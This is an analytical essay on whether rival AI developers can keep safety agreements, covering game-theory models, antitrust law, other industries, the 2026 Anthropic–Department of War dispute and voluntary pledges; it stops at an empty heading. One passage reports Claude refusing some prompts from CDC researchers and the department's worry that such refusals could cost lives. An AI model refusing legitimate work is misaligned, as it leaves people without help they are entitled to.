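Alder does better by releasing, whatever Birch does. If Birch holds, Alder gets 4 instead of 3, and if Birch releases, Alder gets 1 instead of 0. Birch is in the same position, so both release and earn 1 each, although each would earn 3 if both held. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A signed promise doesn't help unless a firm loses something by breaking it.

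The payoffs can include more than money. If Alder's managers would hate to cause a disaster, releasing alone may be worth much less than 4 to them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, mostly treat AI companies as if they cared only about profit. They don't believe this but want to examine a bad case, and they warn that treating companies this way can make the assumption true.

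### Repeated decisions

AI companies release several models a year, so each can respond to what its competitors did last time. Suppose Alder and Birch both hold until one discovers that the other has broken the agreement, after which both release in every round. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

Whether the threat works depends on how much each company cares about later rounds. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one point earned in the next round. It is lower for a company that is impatient or doubts it will still be in business by then.

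If Alder always holds, it earns 3 in every round, which is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If it secretly releases and Birch takes k rounds to find out, Alder earns 4 for k rounds and 1 in every round after that. This is worth

[4(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ]/(1 − δ).

Holding is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 3δᵏ, or

δᵏ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3.

The numerator is what Alder gains in each round before Birch notices, and the denominator is how much Alder's payoff falls when Birch responds. If the payoff for releasing alone rises from 4 to 7, the fraction becomes (7 − 3)/(7 − 1), or 2/3. The table gives the lowest discount factor at which Alder would keep the agreement.

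| Prize for releasing alone | Birch notices after one round | Birch notices after three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

With a discount factor of 0.8, Alder would break the agreement only if the prize were 7 and Birch needed three rounds to notice. Faster detection would then keep Alder in the agreement, even with a prize of 7.

Birch would notice a public launch by Alder within hours. Alder could more easily hide a weakened safeguard, a private sale to one large customer, or a model that only its own staff use. Companies can therefore police an agreement about public releases more easily than one about training or internal use.

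Birch's threat is believable because once Alder is releasing, Birch earns 1 by doing the same and 0 by holding. But under a grim trigger, one false alarm would end the agreement for good. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can stop a mistake from starting a cycle of distrust. They also warn that a vague agreement may leave no clear line between keeping it and breaking it. If Alder and Birch have promised only to withhold "dangerous" systems, each may sincerely think the other cheated first.

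The threat also works only if there is a later round. If Alder expects its next system to put it permanently ahead, Birch will have no chance to punish it, and the companies face the same incentives as if they were deciding only once.

### Trust and liability

Now suppose courts would make a company pay for the harm it causes by releasing alone, which lowers the prize for doing so from 4 to 2. Alder would then rather hold if Birch holds, because 3 is more than 2. But if Birch releases, Alder still prefers to release, because 1 is more than 0. The companies no longer have a motive to cheat a partner they trust. Their remaining problem is mutual assurance, since each wants to hold only if it expects the other to.

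Let p be the probability Alder assigns to Birch holding. Alder expects 3p from holding and 2p + (1 − p) from releasing, so it should hold if p is at least one half. At the original prize of 4, Alder would have done better to release in a single round, however much it trusted Birch. Liability might also reduce the payoff from joint release. If that payoff fell below 0, each company would do better to hold whatever the other did.

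Askell and colleagues use the same comparison to identify five conditions that help companies cooperate:

- high trust, meaning that each company is confident the other will cooperate (a higher p);
- a large shared gain from cooperating (the 3);
- a small loss for a company that cooperates alone (the 0);
- a small gain for a company that breaks the agreement alone (the 4, or the 2 under liability);
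- a bad result for both if neither cooperates (the 1).

Governments could change the third condition by giving some of their contracts only to companies that held back. A company that held back alone might then earn 0.5 instead of 0. With the prize at 2, Alder would need to be only one-third sure that Birch would hold back, rather than half sure.

Askell and colleagues think that liability, regulation and customers' demand for safe products have kept companies in industries such as pharmaceuticals from cutting safety to compete. They expect these pressures to be weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is. Many of the people a model harms never bought it, and damage such as a general loss of trust in online information may be hard to trace to one company. A company also can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is least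 effective at preventing the worst accidents.

They recommend correcting mistaken beliefs about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet higher standards. Correcting beliefs can matter a great deal in an assurance problem, where two companies that would both prefer to hold back may release only because each wrongly expects the other to. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people who favour racing to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, overestimate the benefits of winning and overlook that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Supporters of racing usually assume payoffs like those of the prisoner's dilemma, but if the paper is right, developers may already be facing an assurance problem.

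### A danger to both companies

Suppose that a release by either company exposes both to a disaster, with an average loss of D for each. The payoff for joint restraint is still 3, but every other payoff falls by D. If Birch holds, Alder gets 3 by holding and 4 − D by releasing, so it prefers to hold when D is more than 1. If Birch releases, Alder gets −D by holding and 1 − D by releasing, so it prefers to release however large D is. A shared danger can therefore make restraint possible, but in this simple version it never rules out a race.

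Two formal models reach different conclusions about how much a shared danger helps keep firms to an agreement. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the first company to deploy gains such a large advantage that fear of coming second outweighs the value of waiting. The companies race as if the danger did not exist, however large it is.

Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, two profit-maximising firms each choose how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's.

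The result depends on the hazard, which measures how likely a disaster is at any moment if the firms race:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing;
- between that level and (1 − g)α, they may both race or both keep pace with safety research, and each outcome is stable once both expect it;
- above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is still stable, but racing at full speed whatever happens is not, because even a leader whose rival always races would gain by slowing down for a while.

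Fudenberg and Koh show that in the middle range, between the two boundaries, a grim trigger can sustain a safe pace exactly when both firms prefer it to a race. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, this range runs from 0.5 to 1. In one example within it, both firms would be better off keeping pace together, but a leader that slows down while its rival races gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing.

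That result assumes that each firm can see what the other is doing. If a firm can hide new technology until it deploys it, cooperation in the middle range can survive only up to a certain delay in detection. Putting a constant hazard into the paper's formula, with the same α, β and g and a discount rate of 3, gives a limit of about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6 and about 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9, so firms that face a greater danger can tolerate much slower detection.

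In the model, both firms face the same hazard, but real developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are. Shared beliefs about the facts may matter more for this kind of agreement than shared principles. A company that estimates that the hazard is below the lower boundary will want to race even if it shares all of its rival's values, while two companies with different values may both slow down if they agree about the danger.

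### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

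A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the others. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each chooses s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that is 1 or more. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the probability of disaster is also one half. The table gives this probability for this and several other cases, calculated from the paper's formulas with µ = 1.

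| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Lower enmity makes every case safer, and adding teams makes every case in the table more dangerous. Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows how capable any of them is, because a team that can see a close rival has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead.

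This is compatible with the advice to make AI companies more transparent, because the two results concern different information. In a repeated game, Birch needs to know whether Alder has kept the agreement, while in Armstrong and colleagues' race, the harm comes from knowing how close a rival is to winning. An outside inspector could tell Birch that Alder had met the agreed safety standard without revealing how good Alder's next model was. The signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These audits will help a company trust its rivals only if the company learns what the auditors found.

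The model also leaves out much that would reduce the danger. Its teams can't make agreements and never meet again after their one race. The model is most useful for showing which changes raise or lower the danger, and its probabilities aren't forecasts.

### Signatories with different reasons

Parties to an incompletely theorized agreement, which settles what to do but not why, can lose their reasons for signing at different times. One company may hold back a system because it fears lawsuits, another because its staff would resign, and a third because its founders think a release would be wrong. For the first company, the agreement is what Rawls called a modus vivendi, which a party keeps only while it serves that party's interests.

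Suppose six companies sign an agreement that fails if any one of them leaves, and each has a 0.9 probability of still having its reason for signing after a year. If their reasons are independent, the agreement survives the year with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. If all six share one reason, it survives with probability 0.9. Allowing companies to sign for different reasons makes an agreement easier to reach but, in this example, much less likely to last.

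Independent reasons for keeping an agreement protect against a general collapse. If all six companies rely on the same reason, there is a one-in-ten chance each year that they lose it together. If each has an independent reason with the same chance of failing, the chance that all six lose theirs in the same year is one in a million.

Much therefore depends on whether the agreement can survive a departure. If it needs only five of the six companies, its probability of holding is 0.89 when their reasons for keeping to it are independent, almost as high as when they all share one reason. If it needs only four, the probability with independent reasons is 0.98. An agreement to share warnings about attacks remains useful after one company leaves, but an agreement to keep a hacking tool from the public may be useless as soon as one company sells it.

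The companies' reasons for keeping to the agreement may be less independent than they look. A fall in share prices could make all six desperate for revenue at once. One company's departure can also weaken the others' reasons for staying, as a rival's unrestricted product weakened those of the voice company's utilitarian. If so, the calculation that gave 0.53 may overstate the risk of a first departure and understate the risk that others follow.

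### Chemicals, nuclear power and synthetic DNA

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves, with mixed results. In 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The industry responded with Responsible Care, a set of rules on safety and pollution. In 1988 the main American trade association made following these rules a condition of membership.

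In a 2000 paper, "Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions", Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the pollution records of the programme's members and non-members. They found no evidence that joining made companies improve faster. If anything, members improved more slowly. At the time, the programme had no outside inspectors and no explicit penalties. A company could share in the better reputation without doing the work, and other members had no good way to find out.

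American nuclear operators did better with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO's inspectors regularly visit each plant, grade it and tell the chief executives of other operators how it did. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because the operators believed that one more serious accident at any plant could ruin them all, which in the game's terms is a very large shared downside.

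Inspection and embarrassment weren't always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticisms to the company's board, and the top executives left. Askell and colleagues suggest that INPO may have been more successful than Responsible Care because it has an agreement with the regulator, which can monitor the programme and impose real penalties.

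The operators also had little to gain from cheating one another. In the 1980s most American electricity companies were local monopolies that sold power at regulated prices, so a company that neglected safety could not take its neighbour's customers. AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers worldwide. INPO is good evidence that rivals can inspect one another, but weaker evidence that inspection would keep firms to an agreement they could gain a lot by breaking.

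Companies that make synthetic DNA have a problem closer to that of AI developers. A customer could use their products to build a dangerous virus. In 2009 several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check orders for dangerous sequences and check who is placing them. American government guidance from 2010 recommended screening but did not require it. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier outside the consortium can be cheaper and faster.

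A malicious customer needs only one careless supplier of synthetic DNA, much as a hacker needs only one company that sells an unrestricted AI model. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that nearly all the suppliers they tried had filled disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. Some of those suppliers may have screened in good faith and missed the disguise. But hardly anyone sends such test orders, so a company that screens badly can go unnoticed for years.

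The three industries fit the game fairly well, though they are too few, and differ in too many ways, to prove a general rule. Responsible Care had neither good detection nor a credible penalty. INPO had both, and its members had little to gain by cheating. DNA suppliers have a common standard, but little stops a competitor from ignoring it.

### What competition law allows

The game also describes a cartel. If "hold" means charging a high price and "release" means undercutting the other company, Alder and Birch have the same payoffs and can use the same threats. Competition law is meant to make price-fixing agreements fail, which usually benefits customers. But an agreement to hold back a dangerous system can look much the same to a court.

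Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal "per se", without asking what effect they had. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a court could see a joint promise to slow development as a restriction on output. A safety motive would probably not save the agreement if the court decided that its sole purpose was to restrict output. The companies would be in a better legal position if they paid for safety research together and each decided alone when to release, though existing law only partly protects such joint research.

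A casuist would look for settled cases on each side. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the society lost. Its code stopped engineers from competing on price, and it argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

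A more recent European case shows why the courts are wary. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though the carmakers had the technology to do so. Competitors who meet to agree on a safety standard may treat it as a maximum rather than a minimum.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce American competition law, said in a 2014 statement that companies were unlikely to break that law by sharing technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement covered information such as the signs of an attack and how to defend against it, but not prices, output or business plans.

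Warnings about newly discovered flaws in AI models closely resemble the sharing approved in 2014, and reports of accidents probably do too. Joint methods for testing models resemble that sharing slightly less, but each company can still decide for itself what to do with the results. A rule that no company may release a model that fails a test resembles it even less. A common release date or a cap on computing power is closest to the restrictions that courts condemn. The column *Cuando la seguridad en IA se convierte en un problema de competencia* (2026), in the Mexican newspaper El Financiero, makes a similar distinction and notes that several countries have imposed very large fines on companies that agreed not to innovate.

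The forms of cooperation that seem legally safest do the least to reduce the temptation to release alone. Sharing warnings makes both companies safer, but it hardly changes the 4 that Alder would earn by breaking an agreement to hold. A common release date would address that temptation directly, if the companies were allowed to agree on one. Even checking for violations can cause legal trouble, because Birch might need to know Alder's release plans, which competitors are not supposed to exchange.

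### The argument over an exemption

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for rival developers to slow down together and asked for a limited exemption from competition law. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an exemption, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The two positions may be compatible, since companies can do much useful work on safety without agreeing to slow down.

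Officials were mostly sceptical of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's competition division, was more welcoming and offered to meet any leading developer with a concern. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that no company had asked for a meeting at that point. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

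Private lawsuits are a separate risk. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit, reported on 21 September, which claims that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development and may have harmed paying subscribers. This is only an allegation, and public statements in favour of slowing down don't by themselves prove an agreement. But regulators who favour an agreement can't stop such suits. According to Mondaq, official guidance can persuade a court in a private case, but it sets out only how the agencies themselves intend to act.

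A narrower proposal in Congress, by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, would let companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, had argued in August for a bill to stop competition law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, and Claims Journal reported an effort to pass an exemption as part of the annual defence bill. In early November the Senate had not begun debating that bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. As described, the Banks–Schiff proposal would protect information sharing but not a joint decision to delay a release.

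Most of the competition experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One pointed to the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures. Another feared that new technology could make an exemption written by Congress obsolete. This expert also thought the engineers' case arguably forbids agencies to weigh safety against harm to competition at all, which would rule out the most natural defence of a joint slowdown.

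The agencies have a convenient occasion to give guidance. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported that they were already revising their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000. Companies with a specific plan can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it expects to challenge the plan. Alder and Birch could submit their proposed test, the conditions for passing it and a list of what they would tell each other. That would be slower than signing an agreement privately, but they would learn before committing whether the department was likely to object.

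Firms can exercise some restraint without an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm watches the other and chooses its own speed, and American law generally lets a company decide alone to hold back a product, even if it knows its rivals are doing the same. But each firm has to learn that the other will hold back. If Alder tells Birch privately that it will wait as long as Birch does, a court may treat that as an offer to collude. Alder could instead publish the tests that its own systems must pass before release, without making them depend on what Birch does. Birch would then know what to expect from Alder, though it would have no promise that Alder would keep the tests if Birch released first.

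A government could avoid the problem by requiring every developer to pass the same test. Developers would then be obeying a law rather than an agreement with one another, and even those unwilling to sign an agreement would have to comply. But lawmakers would still have to agree on the test, and developers would have good reason to lobby for one that their own systems already passed.

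## Limits on military and surveillance use of AI

A government can hold developers to a limit, but as a customer it may also want one removed. In 2026 the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, demanded that Anthropic drop two restrictions on military use of its Claude models. OpenAI said it had the same two limits, and announced a contract with the department on the day the department's deadline for Anthropic expired. Both limits named particular uses, so the dispute tests whether developers that seem to agree on a concrete restriction keep to it when a powerful customer objects.

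Developers had been relaxing their military rules for two years. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, though it still forbade customers to develop weapons with its models. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, which it had made in 2018 after staff protested against a Pentagon contract. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave other customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), those terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

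### From negotiation to blacklist

At first, the department did not treat these terms as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

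Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its contractors and other agencies, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

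Anthropic refused on 26 February, complaining that the department's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on either limit (Fortune, 2026). The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced his company's deal. Elon Musk's xAI had already signed one, and the New York Times had reported that Google was close to another, according to Common Dreams.

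Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws. The department's risk assessment, dated 2 March, came from Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

### What each limit covered

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two limits. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person, because current AI models are too unreliable and there are no proper safeguards for using them this way. He thought such weapons might eventually be critical to national defence, and offered to work with the department to make them reliable. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine.

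Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance on civil liberties grounds. The American government can legally buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. Amodei said that where such surveillance was legal, it was only because the law had not caught up with the technology. A promise to use Claude lawfully therefore could not satisfy him.

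OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February, lists both limits among its "red lines" and says that several other developers generally share them. It adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract wording it quotes allows all lawful purposes, and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The directive it cites on such weapons, from January 2023, calls for "appropriate levels" of human judgment and allows weapons that choose their own targets if senior officials approve them.

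The original surveillance clause was also narrower than Anthropic's limit. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, so one could argue that commercially available records were not private, or that monitoring under some rule was constrained. On 2 March OpenAI announced an additional clause that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data, which was Amodei's example. OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use its services.

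The differences are easier to see in particular cases. The table applies the published wording to four invented ones.

| Use | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's published contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A system suggests targets and a soldier approves each attack | Allowed | Allowed |
| A weapon chooses and attacks targets alone, with the department's approval | Forbidden for now | Forbidden only if law or policy requires human control |
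| The department buys phone records to map the movements of everyone in an American city | Forbidden | Unclear at first, apparently forbidden since 2 March |
| The department lawfully and deliberately tracks one American | Apparently allowed, since this isn't mass surveillance | Apparently forbidden since 2 March |

In the last case OpenAI's wording seems stricter than Anthropic's, but the added clause begins "consistent with applicable laws", so the department could argue that it forbids nothing the law allows. The two companies differ most clearly in the second case. Altman's announcement had referred to "human responsibility for the use of force", which is a weaker requirement than human control because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that nobody supervises after launch.

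OpenAI relies on more than the contract to prevent that second case. It supplies its models only through the cloud, and says that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. Cloud-only supply would rule out a drone that must work without a connection, but might not rule out one that receives its targets over a radio link.

### Who would apply the limits

Anthropic could not enforce its restrictions, which existed only in the contract. It could not see the department's prompts, and it could not change or switch off a model once the department had installed it. In practice, the department's staff would have decided whether a use counted as mass surveillance, unless somebody told Anthropic about it.

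OpenAI says it can check the department's compliance itself because it runs the models, chooses the safeguards, updates the classifiers that look for forbidden uses, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the department. It says it can also end the contract if the department breaks it. The Intercept (2026) objected that the public has no proof of any of this. Even if the checks work as described, OpenAI's engineers would be applying a standard defined largely by the law and the department's own policy. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to those rules as they stood when it was signed. The published extract gives a date for the weapons directive but does not explicitly fix the version of surveillance law that applies.

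The department therefore accepted a supplier with more practical power to obstruct it than Anthropic had. This is hard to reconcile with the department's stated fear that Anthropic would interfere with its own models. It is more consistent with Hegseth's complaint about a veto, because OpenAI's contract lets the government decide most of what counts as a forbidden weapon.

### The department's case

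A supplier that forbids lawful uses of something the armed forces depend on is making part of the country's defence policy without answering to the public. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can vote out the head of an AI company. Few people would want a missile manufacturer to decide which wars the army may use its missiles in, and the same objection applies to AI suppliers.

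This argument is stronger when there are few suppliers, and only a handful of companies make frontier models. If all of them had insisted on the same two limits, the department could not have bought a frontier model without accepting them, and the limits would have worked like a law even though Congress had not passed one. For the department, such an agreement among developers would have been worse than a single company insisting on the limits.

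Another argument against these limits is that an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. It also isn't always clear what a limit covers, since spying on a foreign network usually picks up some Americans' messages. Commanders unsure how the supplier would read its terms might avoid a useful and lawful operation.

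Finally, a model can refuse a request without anyone at the company intervening. Claude had refused some prompts from researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic replied that the researchers had been using the ordinary commercial version and that the company had helped fix the problem. A refusal that only annoys a researcher could lead to deaths in combat, so the department had reason to want assurances about how a supplier trained its models as well as about its contract.

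Anthropic accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help move the work to another supplier. A company that refuses to sell a product for one purpose has no veto while the customer can buy a substitute, and the department quickly found one. This rebuts the charge that Anthropic was dictating policy. The practical arguments still gave the department good reason to prefer a supplier with simpler terms, but they are a much stronger justification for ending a contract than for barring contractors from any business with Anthropic, even for civilian work.

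The two sides were closer on reliability than their statements suggest. The directive in OpenAI's contract requires rigorous testing before anyone deploys AI in an autonomous weapon, so the department doesn't claim a right to use unreliable ones. It disagrees with Anthropic about who should judge reliability. The department knows more about weapons, while Anthropic knows more about how its models fail. A joint test with an agreed pass mark might have settled that part of the dispute, but Amodei says the department did not accept his offer of joint research.

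In an interview published by The Singju Post (2026) on 28 February, Amodei argued that Congress should set the limits on surveillance, which would also answer the objection about elected government. Until Congress does so, the department can say that elected lawmakers have chosen not to forbid the purchase of Americans' data, while Anthropic can say that lawmakers have not yet considered what AI can do with that data.

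### The courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the two laws behind the designation required separate cases. The California court blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond. The first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use.

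The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers risks from "any person", not only adversaries, so the majority did not need to find bad intent. The majority held that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too.

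The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. The California judge thought it was punishing Anthropic's speech, while the Washington majority thought it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. The Washington reading, if it stands, is more worrying for other developers, because a company could avoid being punished for speech by negotiating quietly, but refusing a term may itself expose the company to exclusion from military supply chains.

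After the Washington ruling, the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). The California ruling still blocked the wider ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Neither court was asked to decide whether Anthropic's two limits were wise.

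Anthropic's supporters in the Washington case had little in common. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from Catholic theologians, the libertarian Cato Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. They could all oppose the designation without agreeing on whether an army should ever use autonomous weapons. This fits Sunstein's idea of agreement on a result without agreement on the theory.

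### Whether the developers ever agreed

Anthropic kept both limits at considerable risk. It told the California court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they stood. In the end it could bear the loss of military work, and its share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. However, Anthropic was keeping its own rule, so this is not an example of an agreement that held.

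OpenAI's contract also does not fit the model of defection from the game between Alder and Birch, because OpenAI is not known to have promised Anthropic anything. It had dropped its general ban on military use two years earlier. It also says it asked the department to offer every developer the same terms and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. Still, signing the contract on 27 February weakened Anthropic's position when it most needed support. Hegseth had already used the existence of other suppliers as an argument, so competition mattered even if OpenAI broke no promise.

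At least for weapons, the record is best described as agreement on words. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they opposed autonomous weapons, but OpenAI accepted the department's policy as the standard and Anthropic did not. According to Altman, even the department endorsed the principles. The companies' limits also depend on different conditions. Anthropic's would lapse if models became reliable enough and had proper oversight, while OpenAI's contractual limit already applies only where law or the department's policy requires human control.

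Surveillance is harder to explain this way. After 2 March, OpenAI's contract apparently barred the practice that Amodei had described. If the department meant that clause as OpenAI reads it, it had given OpenAI much of what it refused Anthropic, a day before it formally designated Anthropic a risk. In that case, the remaining obstacle may have been weapons or, as the California judge concluded, anger at Anthropic's public criticism.

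The companies' staff may have agreed with each other more than the companies did. On 26 February more than 100 Google workers asked their chief scientist for similar limits on military use of Gemini models, according to Fortune (2026). These workers were not a representative sample, but they and the OpenAI employees who backed Anthropic in court were supporting a competitor.

Evidence that is not yet public could change this assessment. OpenAI has published only parts of its contract, and the wording of xAI's agreement and of any agreement with Google does not appear to be public. The contract draft that Michael sent on 4 March would be especially useful. If it closely matched OpenAI's terms, the dispute by then was probably more about trust and public criticism than about the limits. If it left out the surveillance clause, the department had offered Anthropic less than it gave OpenAI. Outsiders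 also don't know whether the department has asked any company's model to carry out either of the disputed uses, or whether OpenAI's classifiers have ever stopped it from doing so.

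## Developers' pledges to pause or slow down

A developer that promises to pause or slow down could lose its place among the leading companies, while one that limits military use loses some government contracts. Promises to pause or slow down are therefore a harder test of whether competitors can keep to a restriction. AI developers have made safety promises since 2023, and much of what they did afterwards is public.

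### The first commitments

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. The companies promised, for example, to have outsiders test their models before release and to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, but they did not promise to slow down.

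*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored the 16 companies' compliance based on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it would also have scored zero, so the scores partly reflect how much companies disclosed, though the public can't rely on a promise that nobody outside the company can check.

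At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries came closer to a pledge to pause. Each promised to publish thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below them. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had reached them.

### Promises that depend on rivals

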